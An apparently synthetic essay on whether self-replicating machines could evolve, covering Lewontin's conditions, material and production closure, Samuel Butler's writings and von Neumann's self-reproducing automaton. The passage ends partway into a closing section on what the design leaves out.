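# Self-replicating and self-improving robots as the start of a new evolution

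## What machines would need in order to evolve

A self-replicating machine builds further working machines of its own kind. In 1683 the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle objected to Descartes' view that animals are machines, remarking that a pair of dogs will in time produce a third dog, but a pair of watches never produces a third watch. After Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, writers began to discuss whether machines might evolve as plants and animals do, if they could multiply and if their copies differed slightly and passed the differences on. Taylor and Dorin (2020) trace this history in *Rise of the Self-Replicators* and find several long discussions of machine evolution within ten years of Darwin's book. Later writers suggested that robots, unlike living things, might redesign themselves on purpose and so begin their own line of descent that changes far faster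 than anything in nature.

Self-replication in this sense does not require exact copies. Some engineers use "replication" only for perfect copying and "reproduction" when the offspring vary, but other authors define the terms differently, so Taylor and Dorin treat them as synonyms and distinguish three kinds of machine instead. A standard replicator makes faithful copies of itself. An evolvable replicator (their "evo-replicator") makes copies that inherit variations on which natural selection can act. A manufacturing replicator (their "maker-replicator") can also make other goods, such as solar collectors or refined metal. Its appeal is economic, because once someone pays for the first machine, the population keeps doubling by itself. A manufacturing replicator could also be evolvable, but most people who work on manufacturing replicators consider evolution a danger and try to design machines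 that cannot evolve.

It is harder to settle how much a machine must do for itself to count as self-replicating. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a photocopied page, which does not copy itself because the scanner and the copier are not parts of the page. A computer file likewise depends on an operating system. NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982) considers a robot that only has to push a fuse into a second, otherwise finished robot. It has made another of its kind, but only because the parts were so complex that hardly anything remained to do. Victor Zykov and colleagues at Cornell University therefore treat self-replication as a matter of degree, as Zyga (2007) reports in *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction*. Their measure is higher when the copy closely resembles the original and the machine is complex relative to its parts. It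 is lower when the process needs a lot of outside help, though some is always needed, as animals also need a suitable environment.

### Lewontin's conditions

The standard account of what evolution requires comes from biology. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which biologists usually call variation, heredity and differential fitness. Individuals in a population differ, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and some variants survive and reproduce at a higher rate than others. Where all three hold, the population will change. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, and he applied the principles to molecules, cells and whole populations as well as organisms, so they could also apply to machines. A population of robots would meet the conditions if some had a differently geared arm, the robots they built tended to have the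 same gearing, and the gearing affected how quickly a robot could build another.

The obvious way for a machine to pass on its traits is through a description, a set of stored instructions that the parent follows to build an offspring and also copies into it. The offspring then inherits any change in the description and can pass it on in turn. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out this arrangement in the 1940s.

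If machines copy themselves exactly, their population grows without evolving. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben discuss a planned lunar replicator that builds two offspring per generation. After 13 generations there would be about two million machines, and with perfect copying the last would be just as good as the first. Ellery and Eiben want to keep the copies exact, so they propose protecting the stored instructions with error-correcting codes, though they acknowledge that these might only slow evolution, since some errors will eventually get through.

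Machines that make copying errors can evolve only if some of the altered copies work. LaBar, Adami and Hintze, in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, tested how well replicators evolve in Avida, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. They generated three billion random programs, found 170 that could replicate, and let each of them evolve for 1,000 generations. Most more than doubled their fitness, mainly by copying themselves faster. About 3 percent did not, and LaBar and colleagues class these as evolutionarily sterile. In a second test, which rewarded new abilities, Avida's standard ancestor, which researchers had written by hand, did worse than all 58 random replicators of the same length. These results come from one simulated world, but they give some reason to doubt that a replicator engineers design from scratch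 would be a good starting point for evolution.

Natural selection does not require scarcity, though people often picture it as a fight over limited resources and Darwin came to the idea through Malthus's work on overpopulation. Lewontin pointed out that selection occurs between two strains of bacteria in an excess of nutrient broth if their division times differ. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) made this more precise with an example in which every individual splits into two, type A after one day and type B after two. Each individual leaves the same number of offspring, but type A multiplies by 2 every day and type B by only √2, or about 1.41, so type A takes over. Summaries of natural selection based only on the number of offspring are therefore incomplete, because selection depends on the rate of increase.

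The same arithmetic works for robots. Imagine 1,000 machines with unlimited resources, of which 999 double their number every 12 months. The remaining one is a variant, and its line doubles every *d* months. After *t* months the ratio of variants to ordinary machines is (1/999) × 2^(*t*/*d* − *t*/12), and the two kinds are level when

*t* = log₂(999) ÷ (1/*d* − 1/12), where log₂(999) ≈ 9.96.

| Variant doubles every | Time until the two kinds are level | Ordinary machines by then |
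|---|---|---|
| 11 months | about 110 years | about 10³⁶ |
| 6 months | about 10 years | about 1 million |

An advantage of one month in twelve is large by the standards of biology, but a variant with that advantage would still need more than a century to catch up. The assumption of unlimited resources also breaks down at the numbers in the last column. At one kilogram each, 10³⁶ machines would outweigh the Sun about half a million times, so shortages would end the exponential growth long before the eleven-month variant caught up. Selection would then depend less on copying speed and more on which machines obtained materials and lasted longest. The six-month variant, however, could take over while the whole population was still no larger than a car maker's yearly output.

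### Parts, materials, energy and upkeep

Under Lewontin's conditions, things can evolve without owning mines, factories or power supplies. Lewontin described experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who put RNA molecules in a test tube with an enzyme that copies RNA and the building blocks it uses. Mutants arose and selection acted on them. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders copying, one mutant doubled in 2.0 minutes, while the original type took 4.1. The RNA made neither the enzyme nor the building blocks. This is scaffolded reproduction, in which the copying machinery belongs to something else, as it does when a cell copies a virus. Machines could evolve in the same way if people did the copying, for as long as people continued to do it.

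*The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, sets out two further conditions for an evolution separate from that of living things. The first is production closure, which means that the system can make every one of its own components. A factory that makes all its own parts from a supplier's steel and copper meets this condition but lacks the second, material closure, because it does not gather all its raw materials from the place where it operates. If it dug up every material it needed on site but could not make its own bearings, it would have material closure without production closure.

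*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives a simple test for the first condition. The test is to imagine taking the whole factory apart, list every part, and check whether the factory could have made each one. It must also make enough of each, fast enough. When designers find a gap, they add another machine to fill it, but that machine's own parts may create new gaps, so designers have to repeat the process many times. Microchips are the biggest problem because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. They head the list of "vitamin parts", the engineers' term for the small share of components that an otherwise self-sufficient system would import (4 to 10 percent in some studies of manufacturing in space).

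Freitas and Merkle know of no logical obstacle to full closure, and they quote an argument that it already exists because the factories of the United States, taken together, can evidently produce more factories. The objection is that those factories depend on people, whom no factory makes. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system that produces all of its own structure counts as self-replicating, whoever controls it. That seems a fair way to account for parts, but it does not help much in deciding whether machines could evolve separately, because the people who run the factories also decide which ones to copy.

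A fully closed replicator still takes in matter and energy, but it finds them locally and manages the supply itself. It needs enough energy, in usable forms, both to run and to build a successor. Taylor and Dorin mention energy closure as a possible third condition, or as one aspect of material closure.

Machines would also need to maintain themselves. Edward Moore, who proposed "artificial living plants" in 1956, noted that a machine that reproduces fast enough can tolerate some failures and so needs less maintenance. This probably becomes less true as machines grow more complex and take longer to build a successor, because they have to survive until it is finished. Engineers have made some progress on coping with damage. *This terrifying, AI-designed robot will never stop chasing you* (Howard, 2026) describes robots from Northwestern University built from linked modules, each with its own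 motor, battery and computer. They find new ways of moving after a researcher removes a limb, though this is still far from making a new one. *How Self-healing Materials Could Make Robots More Resilient* (Dam, 2026) covers materials that restore a robot's function after damage, including heat-responsive grippers.

Evolving machines would need a way to recycle dead machines. Dead organisms rot, and other organisms eat them, but dead robots would pile up, clog the site and lock away the metals that the next generation needs. The problem is worse for an evolving population than for a population of identical copies because, as Ellery and Eiben observe, an evolving population also produces failed experiments, which would waste resources unless something scavenged them efficiently.

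All of this assumes that one can tell where the machine ends and its surroundings begin, but that boundary can be defined in at least three ways. It can be a physical enclosure. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, list among the goals for an artificial cell a membrane that lets molecules, energy and information through while preserving the cell's identity. The boundary can also be a line around the processes by which a system maintains itself, an idea with its own body of theory. Or it can mark the unit on which selection acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* calls this unit an "interactor", an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that leads some such entities to be copied more than others. These boundaries can fall in different places. If a thousand specialised robots can only copy themselves together,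 as a factory, each robot has its own casing, but selection between lineages would act on factories.

### Random change and self-design

A lineage of machines that met all these requirements could improve in two ways. The first is the way organisms evolve, in which copying errors or other blind changes alter the description. Most of these changes are harmful or have no effect, but the few useful ones spread because their carriers multiply faster. The second is self-design, in which a machine works out a better version of itself or its offspring and builds it. NASA's team envisioned an intermediate case for its lunar factory, in which engineers on Earth, rather than the machines, could redesign later copies by remote control.

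Some milder departures from biology lie between blind mutation and self-design. Taylor and Dorin suggest that a parent robot might copy the state of its control system, including everything it has learned, directly into its offspring, which animals cannot do. Godfrey-Smith argues that natural selection can work on variation that isn't random, so this would still count as evolution if some lineages then multiplied faster than others. But selection explains less of the outcome when the variation already points in a useful direction.

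Self-design might be faster than waiting for chance improvements. In the doubling example, a variant that doubles every 11 months arises once, by luck, and takes 110 years to become as numerous as the original. If the machines instead found the same improvement by design and shared it, so that every machine built only the new version from then on, half of all machines would be of the new kind after one doubling, a year later. Designers can also test a change in simulation before building it, and combine several changes that would each be useless alone. The process could even speed itself up. If a machine improves its own ability to design, its successor makes the next improvement sooner or makes a bigger one. Writers on AI call this recursive self-improvement.

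One reason for doubt is that everything above assumes a machine that understands its own workings well enough to improve them, and Taylor and Dorin, writing in 2020, knew of no serious scientific investigation of self-designing machines. They also conclude from sixty years of robotics that nobody can foresee everything a machine will meet in the real world, and that machines that learn or evolve there cope better than machines whose designers tried to plan for everything. A robot designer would face the same difficulty as a human one. A mistake in a shared design would also go into every new machine at once, while a bad mutation usually dies with its carrier.

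More recent work in software has built part of what self-design would need. *Dalek* (2026) describes a program that repairs itself, takes in changes to its own code, and passes those changes on when it reproduces. But the tasks, the diagnoses and the evaluation of results all come from outside the program. To design itself, it would have to make those judgements too.

Hardware is further behind. In 2020 Taylor and Dorin reported that nobody had built a large physical self-replicator of the kind that von Neumann or NASA imagined, and they thought large evolvable ones were the least likely kind to appear soon. As of late 2026, no physical machine meets all the requirements, though several meet one or two. The Northwestern robots, for example, got their shape from simulated evolution and keep working after severe damage, but they do not build other robots. The ten cases below begin with an essay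 by Samuel Butler in 1863 and end with the humanoid factories and the arguments over AI of 2026. Each is judged by which requirements the machines met by themselves and which ones people or the surroundings took care of.

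## Samuel Butler's argument that machines evolve through human hands

Fontenelle's pair of watches never produces a third, but watchmakers make new watches that resemble earlier models. The English writer Samuel Butler (1835–1902) built an account of machine evolution on this fact. He read *On the Origin of Species* soon after moving to New Zealand, where he farmed sheep. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines" under the name Cellarius. In 1865 he sent the paper a second article, "Lucubratio Ebria", which took the opposite view. *Canterbury Pieces* contains both. He developed the first argument further in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator visits a remote country whose people have destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years, and he translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded them to do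 so.

It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. In a letter of 11 May 1872, he told Darwin that he had only wanted to show how a little ingenuity and distortion could defend an absurd proposition. In the preface to the second edition, he denied laughing at Darwin and hinted that the natural target was another book that misused analogy. That book was probably Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), which the letter to Darwin mentions. It argued from likenesses between nature and the Bible that God had made both. Taylor and Dorin's chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin* nevertheless takes the treatise to represent Samuel Butler's own thinking, because it grew out of his earlier articles. The argument is worth testing either way, because later writers, including Alan Turing in 1951, took it seriously.

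### Descent, selection and dependence

Butler first argues that machines descend from earlier machines. In the 1863 letter he traces all machinery back to the lever and marvels at how far it has developed to reach the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the time. He says watches developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. Machines also keep useless remnants of earlier forms, as animals do. In *Erewhon* a man examines the narrator's tobacco pipe and decides that the small knob under the bowl is a remnant of a broad foot that once kept the hot pipe from marking the table.

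Butler argues that "subservience to the use of man" plays the role among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants: people copy the machines that serve them well and abandon the rest. The treatise in *Erewhon* adds that people cannot easily stop, because anyone who keeps inferior machines or fails to invent better ones falls behind competitors. Machines cannot advance by struggling with one another, as animals do, so people struggle on their behalf. Taylor and Dorin, in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), describe this as people and machines evolving together, with market economics driving the process.

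Butler argues finally that people have come to depend on machines. According to the treatise, if people lost all their machines, all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics, all but a few stragglers would die within six weeks. Losing steam power alone would be like doubling the population without adding food, because steam had allowed the population to grow. Stokers, miners, coal merchants and the crews of coal ships spend their working lives keeping engines supplied, and Butler suspects that more people already tend machines than tend other people. He expects humans to be treated as horses and dogs are now, and treated well, because the machines will still need people to breed and repair them. In 1863 he proposed destroying every machine at once, and thought that if people could not do this, they were already enslaved. The Erewhonians decide to destroy the machines invented in the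 previous 271 years, after a long dispute over whether to spare a washerwoman's mangle.

The first two steps describe fairly convincingly how machinery changed. The third moves too quickly from people depending on machines to machines ruling people. People depended on grain at least as much as on steam, and spent even more labour on it, yet hardly anyone would say that wheat ruled them. To rule in a stronger sense, machines would have to take over some of the decisions. Butler tries to show that this had begun. He points to the governor, which regulates an engine's speed without the driver, and to engines that oil themselves. He also stresses that steam engines "eat" for themselves, whereas a plough runs on what a man or a horse has eaten. These are early examples of machines taking over part of their own upkeep and energy supply, though miners still had to dig the coal.

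Butler is alarmed by how fast machines are changing, not by any existing machine. They had changed enormously in a thousand years, while conscious life had perhaps existed for twenty million.

### The clover and the bee

The obvious objection is that machines do not reproduce. The American botanist Asa Gray made this point in passing in 1860, three years before Butler's letter, when he compared improvements in boats with the evolution of species. Gray wrote that if boats could reproduce, their variations would spread like those of domestic cattle.

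In 1863 Butler more or less accepted the objection. He noted that machines already helped to make machines, but thought they would depend on people to continue their species until they developed reproductive organs, which he could hardly imagine. By 1872 he had a better answer. The treatise argues that a reproductive system is simply a system for reproduction, and that other machines have systematically produced nearly every machine there is. People have to make them do it, but many plants likewise need insects to fertilise them. Butler says red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee (he calls it the humble bee), yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. "The humble bee is a part of the reproductive system of the clover," he writes, so people may equally be part of the reproductive system of machines.

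This does show that a species can reproduce and evolve even if it needs another species' help. But the bee does much less for the clover than people do for a steam engine. The bee carries the clover's hereditary material between flowers in pollen without adding to it, and the clover builds the seed. People keep the steam engine's plans, choose what to change, and either build the parts or run the machines that build them. A virus would be a closer comparison, since its reproduction is also scaffolded, but even a virus brings its own genes into the cell, whereas an engine does not supply the plans for making another.

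A second form of the objection is that machines do not produce their own kind. A thimble, for example, is made by a machine, not by another thimble. Butler replies that a butterfly does not directly produce a butterfly either. It lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar, then a chrysalis, then a butterfly. He adds that most ants and bees never breed, and suggests that a few classes of machine might likewise be fertile while the others do different work. He says a complicated machine is really "a city or society". Each part of a steam engine has its own breeders, which make only that part, and other machinery and labour put the parts together.

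The butterfly and ant comparisons fit different machines. The butterfly's cycle returns to a butterfly, so it fits a lathe that makes parts for other lathes. A thimble produces nothing further, so it is more like a sterile worker ant. Butler does not address a problem with the ant comparison. Worker ants can evolve without breeding because the queen carries the same genes and passes them on, but the machine that stamps thimbles contains no comparable record of the whole society of machines. If it improves by accident, the improvement is not passed on to the lathe that will make its successor.

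Joint reproduction, in which machines reproduce as a group rather than singly, is still the strongest of Butler's ideas. The later argument about American factories that Freitas and Merkle quote also shifts the focus to the whole group. But joint reproduction makes it harder to say what is evolving, because one lathe may make parts for a hundred kinds of engine, and the lathe's success depends on all of them.

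### What carries the heredity

Victorian machines clearly met two of Lewontin's three conditions, since they varied and manufacturers built some designs in far larger numbers than others. The third condition, heredity, is less clear because Butler does not say what carries it. It could be drawings, the skills of machine builders, or existing machines.

Suppose a foundry makes one engine with a valve slightly wider than the drawing specifies, and the engine runs better. Later engines will have the wider valve only if someone notices and changes the drawing. A change to the drawing is therefore like a mutation, while a change to a single engine is like a scar, which an animal's offspring don't inherit. In a workshop without drawings, the craftsman's memory and habits preserve the design. An engineer can also take an old engine apart and copy it, so the engine itself can serve as a record, but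 only for someone who knows how to read it.

Machines pass on some traits directly. A lathe that cuts slightly inaccurate screws may supply a bad screw to the next lathe, which will then cut inaccurate screws too. But machinists measure and correct such errors, so this inheritance probably accounts for little of the change that impressed Butler. His own thought experiment also suggests this, because the loss of machinery is fatal in it only if people lose their knowledge of mechanics too. Otherwise they could start building again.

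Because drawings and skills provide heredity, machine designs can meet all three conditions. By Godfrey-Smith's argument, it does not matter that engineers introduce most of the differences on purpose. Deliberate selection does not matter either. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes a 1910 editorial in *Century Path*, an American Theosophist newsletter, that rejected the comparison between biological evolution and technology because technology requires conscious human selection. But cattle breeding also requires conscious selection, and breeds of cattle still change by descent. The same issue came up again in 2026, in the dispute over whether AI could evolve beyond human control.

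Even if machines evolve through human hands, they need not evolve in their own interest. If two engines do the same work and one burns less coal, buyers will prefer it, and engines will come to need less coal over time. We would hardly expect this if machines were exploiting the people who serve them. Butler answers that machines "serve that they may rule", meaning that they multiply by being useful. But this is true of anything people breed or manufacture, including sheep and umbrellas, and it gives no reason to expect that a trait which benefits a machine at its owner's expense would spread.

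Butler could have drawn a better defence from the clover than the one he gives. Bees choose which flowers to visit, yet flowers do not evolve simply to suit bees, and some orchids attract them without providing any nectar. This is possible because an orchid carries its own genes, so a mutation that helps it deceive bees passes into its seeds whether or not the bees benefit. Machines can also work against their buyers' interests, for example by wearing out early or being expensive to replace, but usually because a manufacturer designed them that way and profits from it. As long as people hold the designs, most of the conflicts of interest are between people.

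Butler's point about competition still holds. Each mill owner may have good reason to buy a better loom, even if none of them wants the resulting dependence and none can escape it alone. Selection by buyers can lead to an outcome that no buyer chose, even if the machines have no interests.

### Machines as limbs

"Lucubratio Ebria", roughly "drunken night-thoughts", rejects the 1863 letter. Writing as if the letter were someone else's, Butler calls it a mistake to treat machines as living things with their own identity and to expect them to triumph over mankind. He argues that they are extra limbs. An early ape that picked up a stick had lengthened its arm, and people have been adding to their bodies ever since, which makes man a "vertebrate machinate mammal". An umbrella is an organ for keeping off the rain, a pocket-book holds part of the memory, and a train is a "seven-leagued foot which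 five hundred may own at once". Butler concludes that a rich man is a more highly organised creature than a poor one, and that one could classify people by horsepower.

In *Erewhon*, this view becomes the only serious reply to the treatise, and it loses the debate. Butler seems to have had a higher opinion of it than the Erewhonians did. In his 1901 preface, he wrote that it had led him to the theory of heredity in his book *Life and Habit*, which he still considered sound in outline. *Babbage Meets Darwin* connects the view to the modern idea of the extended phenotype, which includes the effects of an organism's genes outside its body, such as a beaver's dam.

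The two views agree on most of the facts, including that people invent, choose and build the machines, but they disagree about what selection acts on. If machines are limbs, selection acts on people together with their equipment, and a good loom spreads because weavers who own one prosper. If machines form their own lineages, a loom could spread even where its users end up worse off.

The limb view gives a better account of who was in control in the 1860s. Its weakness is that machines do not stay attached to their owners. A beaver's dam mainly helps that beaver and its relatives, whereas strangers can copy a loom, and the design can outlast the firm that invented it. So designs have their own line of descent, separate from any human family's, as the 1863 letter held. Even the limb view's advocate in *Erewhon* worries that machines will make the strong and the weak so nearly equal that natural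 selection on the human body will relax, until the body is little more than a remnant like the knob on the pipe.

### Eliot's and Marshall's machines

The novelist George Eliot (the pen name of Mary Ann Evans) wrote about machine evolution in "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). A character named Trost maintains that machines will always depend on people. The narrator answers that they need less and less attention as they improve, and may eventually acquire "conditions of self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction", which are nearly the same abilities that Butler's machines lacked. He expects unskilled workers to lose their jobs first and the most intellectual last, before humanity dies out. He also expects machines to replace people without becoming conscious, whereas Butler's treatise opens by arguing that they may become conscious. Butler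 believed that Eliot had "cribbed" from *Erewhon*, but *Babbage Meets Darwin* finds it quite possible that she reached these ideas independently. She had read Darwin's book within days of its publication and later became his friend.

Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, had already described machines evolving without human help in about 1867. "Ye Machine", a paper he wrote for a discussion club in Cambridge, describes a machine that learns. Its brain consists of wheels joined by bands. Whenever two wheels turn together, the band between them tightens, so that in future one tends to move the other. Marshall then supposed that such a machine might make others like itself, with slight accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings would obtain fuel most easily and stay active longest, and natural selection would be "in full operation". He also imagined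 a very powerful machine digging its own coal where nobody had known there was any.

This meets Lewontin's three conditions without buyers or breeders, and more clearly than anything in Butler. Few people knew of the paper because it did not appear in print until 1994. Marshall took for granted the hardest part, which is how a machine could make another like itself and pass the differences on. Von Neumann was the first to work out an answer, some eighty years later.

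## Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

Marshall supposed that a machine could make others like itself, but John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-American mathematician and computer pioneer, began with a reason to think that none could. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts. To build another machine, a machine seems to need a complete description of it, plus equipment to read the description and carry it out. The builder should therefore always be more complicated than what it builds, and machines building machines should get simpler with every generation. Yet organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. Von Neumann presented this conflict in a lecture in September 1948, which he published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951). He developed his answer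 in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949 and in a manuscript he never finished.

Von Neumann's motive was partly practical. According to *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, he wanted machines complex enough to solve hard problems in science and engineering, and he saw reproduction and evolution as a way to get them.

Von Neumann first had to choose the machine's parts. If each part can already do what a whole organism does, nothing remains to explain, much as with NASA's robot that only has to insert a fuse. If the parts are single atoms, the problem becomes one of chemistry. He settled on about a dozen kinds of simple part, such as girders, switches and muscles, and imagined the machine floating in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of them. He admitted that this left out half of the problem, perhaps the more important half, because it didn't explain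 how to make such parts from real matter.

### Constructor, copier and controller

In the 1930s Alan Turing had shown that a single computing machine can do the work of any other, provided it has a description of the other machine on its tape. Von Neumann carried this idea over from computing to building. His design has three units. Unit A is a universal constructor, which builds any machine, within the given set of parts, for which it has a description. Unit B copies descriptions. Unit C is a controller that switches the other two on and off. If φ(X) stands for the description of a machine X, reproduction goes as follows:

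1. The parent consists of A + B + C and the description φ(A + B + C).
2. C switches on A, which reads the description and builds a second A + B + C. The new machine has no description yet.
3. C switches on B, which copies the description without interpreting it.
4. C inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it. The offspring now consists of A + B + C and φ(A + B + C), just like the parent.

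In the 1949 version, A uses up the description as it reads, so B goes first and makes two copies, one for A to use and one for the offspring. This leaves the parent with no description, so it cannot reproduce again unless B makes a third copy.

Using the description in two different ways avoids an infinite regress. If a machine had to carry a description of everything inside it, that description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. In von Neumann's later grid model, where a machine is a pattern of square cells, describing a block of *n* cells takes at least 2*n* + 12 cells, so each attempt to include the description would require an even larger one. A machine of 10,000 cells needs a description of at least 20,012 cells, and describing both together would take at least 60,036.

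Von Neumann's description covers only A + B + C, not itself. A reads the description to build the offspring's body, and B copies the description for the offspring without interpreting the symbols. The design is not circular, because an engineer could specify A, B and C completely before writing φ(A + B + C). A must be able to follow any description and B must be able to copy any, so neither depends on this particular one.

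This also deals with the original worry about complexity. A parent must contain something as complicated as its offspring, but that can be a description, and B can copy a description of any length without getting bigger. Living cells similarly read their DNA to make proteins and copy it separately for their daughter cells. Von Neumann compared his description to a gene in 1948, five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA, but he thought a natural gene probably holds only general cues and not a complete description.

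Von Neumann's machine carries a description of its own design and the equipment to read and copy it, so in principle a line of such machines could pass on design changes without people.

### Why the machine does not inspect itself

A machine could instead examine its own body, work out what it consists of, and build a duplicate. Von Neumann considered this but preferred a stored description because it lets the machine skip the examination. A description is also easier to copy than a machine, since it is a single chain that B can follow from one end to the other. A machine's parts connect in all directions, so it is hard even to keep track of which ones have been listed.

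A more serious problem is that the inspector has to send a part a signal to find out what it does, and the signal may set off other parts and change the machine being copied. A stored description does not change while A and B read it. Von Neumann also suspected that self-inspection would lead to a logical paradox, like the one that arises when a definition refers to a list of all definitions, including itself.

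Von Neumann was right that parts must stay still while a machine reads them, but his suspicion about paradoxes was too general. Between 1975 and 1977, Richard Laing devised a scheme in which machines reproduce by inspecting themselves. Freitas and Merkle describe his machines as strings of cells that slide along one another, detect and change each other's states, and so build more strings. Other researchers later simulated worm-shaped replicators that read a genetic code from their own shape.

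The choice matters for evolution because it determines whether offspring inherit changes that the parent acquired during its life. If a machine with a stored description bends its arm, its offspring still have straight arms. A machine that copies its own body passes on the bent arm, but it can also pass on useful changes. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired changes Lamarckian. *The Next Evolution* reports that several writers doubt whether reproduction by self-inspection would be reliable, and that nobody yet understands well how such machines would perform against ones with stored descriptions.

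In software, the line between self-inspection and reproduction from a description is sometimes unclear because a program's code is both its body and its description. Others had cited Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs, as an example of self-inspection, but Taylor argues in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* that its programs reproduce genetically, from a description.

### What the offspring inherit

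Von Neumann next added a device F, which can be any machine at all. If the description is φ(A + B + C + F), the parent builds an offspring that contains F as well as the three units needed for reproduction. A machine of this kind is a manufacturing replicator, since F can do other work or be a product in its own right. It is also evolvable, as becomes clear from what happens when one element changes at random:

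| Where the change occurs | Usual result |
|---|---|
| A, B or C in the parent | The parent can no longer reproduce properly |
| The description of A, B or C | The offspring has a faulty unit and is sterile |
| F in the parent | The parent's F changes, but its offspring get the original F |
| The description of F | The offspring have a new device, F′, and pass it on |

If a random change makes C switch on B at the wrong moment, the new machine might be built without a description and be unable to reproduce. If the change is in the description of F, reproduction continues, because A builds whatever the description specifies and B copies the altered symbols as faithfully as the old ones. Von Neumann observed that real mutations are similar, in that most are harmful but a few survive and spread.

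The machines would meet Lewontin's conditions if the difference between F and F′ affected how fast they multiplied, for example if F were a device for catching floating parts and F′ caught them faster. In the 1949 lecture, von Neumann showed how such a variation could be passed on, but he did not work out what would favour one variation over another.

In his manuscript, von Neumann also considered a different source of change, devices that alter the machine's description in response to what happens to the machine. He wrote that these would not be difficult to build in. The machine's offspring could then inherit the results of its experience, even though the machine never inspects its own body. This comes close to self-design, although the machine would still need some way to tell which alterations were improvements. Von Neumann called the idea a step in the right direction that needed much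 more analysis.

### From floating parts to a grid

Von Neumann planned to work the idea out in five models and got furthest with two. One of these was the kinematic model, the machine in the reservoir. In June 1948 he described its eight kinds of part to a small group of friends. Four kinds handled signals, and the others were a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts when stimulated, an organ that welds parts together and one that cuts them apart. The machine would identify the parts that bumped into it by testing them. For instance, a girder does not pass on a signal, and a muscle shortens when it receives one. To join two girders, the machine would use muscles to pull their ends together and then weld them.

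Such a machine involves a lot of geometry that has little to do with the logic of reproduction. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested replacing the reservoir with a grid, and this became the cellular model. It is an endless sheet of square cells, each in one of 29 states. At each tick of a clock, every cell takes a new state that depends on its own state and those of its four neighbours. A machine is a pattern of states on this sheet. It reproduces by extending an arm into an empty area and setting the cells there, one after another, to the states the description specifies. The new machine stays inactive until it is complete, and then the parent starts it with a single signal.

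The grid simplifies the logic but makes it difficult for machines to move, because shifting a whole pattern across the sheet would be about as complex as reproducing it. The description therefore has to specify a location for the offspring where it will not overlap its parent. If a machine has several offspring, it must place each one at a new site, and the sites must leave room for all later generations.

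Von Neumann stopped work on the manuscript in 1953. His colleague Arthur Burks completed the design after his death and published it in 1966. A single machine with its description would take up roughly 200,000 cells, and simulating one reproduction would take at least twice as many, which was far beyond the computers of the time. *From Idea to Reality* dates the first implementation, a somewhat simplified one by Pesavento, to 1995. The computer scientist Moshe Sipper's list of self-replication research also mentions implementations by Signorini and by Beuchat and Haenni. The logic therefore works in practice, at least in a world as orderly as the grid.

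### The threshold of complexity

Von Neumann concluded that a machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can only build machines simpler than itself, while one above that threshold can build machines as complex as itself or more so, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions if one started with one or two dozen simple kinds of part. He acknowledged that he had no exact definition of complexity, but he roughly meant the difficulty of what a machine can do, not how intricate it looks.

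His design shows that a machine with the right parts can get past this threshold, but not where the threshold lies, which depends heavily on how much the surroundings provide. The shortest self-replicating programs that LaBar and colleagues found in Avida had eight instructions. They could be this short because Avida has ready-made instructions for setting aside memory, copying a line of code, and splitting off the offspring. Simple physical replicators can also rely on their surroundings for most of the process. Copying alone therefore need not require much complexity, and the threshold makes more sense as a claim about machines that have to organise the whole construction themselves.

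Barry McMullin, a researcher in artificial life, argues that von Neumann designed such an elaborate machine mainly to explain how complexity can grow by evolution, rather than to solve the problem of copying. A set of university lecture notes, *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, similarly describes him as looking for the point beyond which machines could reproduce without outside control and possibly become more complex.

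There is good evidence that von Neumann wanted more than copying. He noted that growing crystals also reproduce in a naive sense, and suggested excluding them by requiring that a self-reproducing system be able to undergo heritable mutations. The last of the manuscript's five questions is whether machines that build machines can progress from simple types to increasingly complicated ones. The universal constructor would also be an odd choice if he had only wanted copying, because a machine can reproduce without universal construction. Later researchers showed this by designing much smaller replicators for similar grids, in which the description circulates around a loop.

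A universal constructor makes more sense if the machines are meant to become more complex. Because A can build any machine from the available parts, a line of machines can go from a simple F to a very complicated one while A, B and C stay the same. Only the description has to change and get longer. *From Idea to Reality* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who saw the same principle in biology, where evolution can extend the genetic instructions without redesigning the basic biochemistry each time.

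Von Neumann answered the question about evolution less fully than the questions about construction and copying. He made only a few remarks on it in the manuscript, and he thought it needed a clearer definition of efficiency. McMullin is probably right about the aim, but von Neumann's argument only shows that a path from simple machines to complex ones exists. It gives no reason to expect that random changes and selection would follow that path, and no estimate of how long they would take.

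### What the design leaves out

Neither model includes energy. Von Neumann set it aside at first and thought of adding a battery later as another kind of part. Material is not scarce in either model. In the kinematic model, more parts are always floating by, and in the cellular model, a machine makes new parts by changing the states of empty cells. The problem of material closure, which any physical design would have to solve, therefore does not arise.

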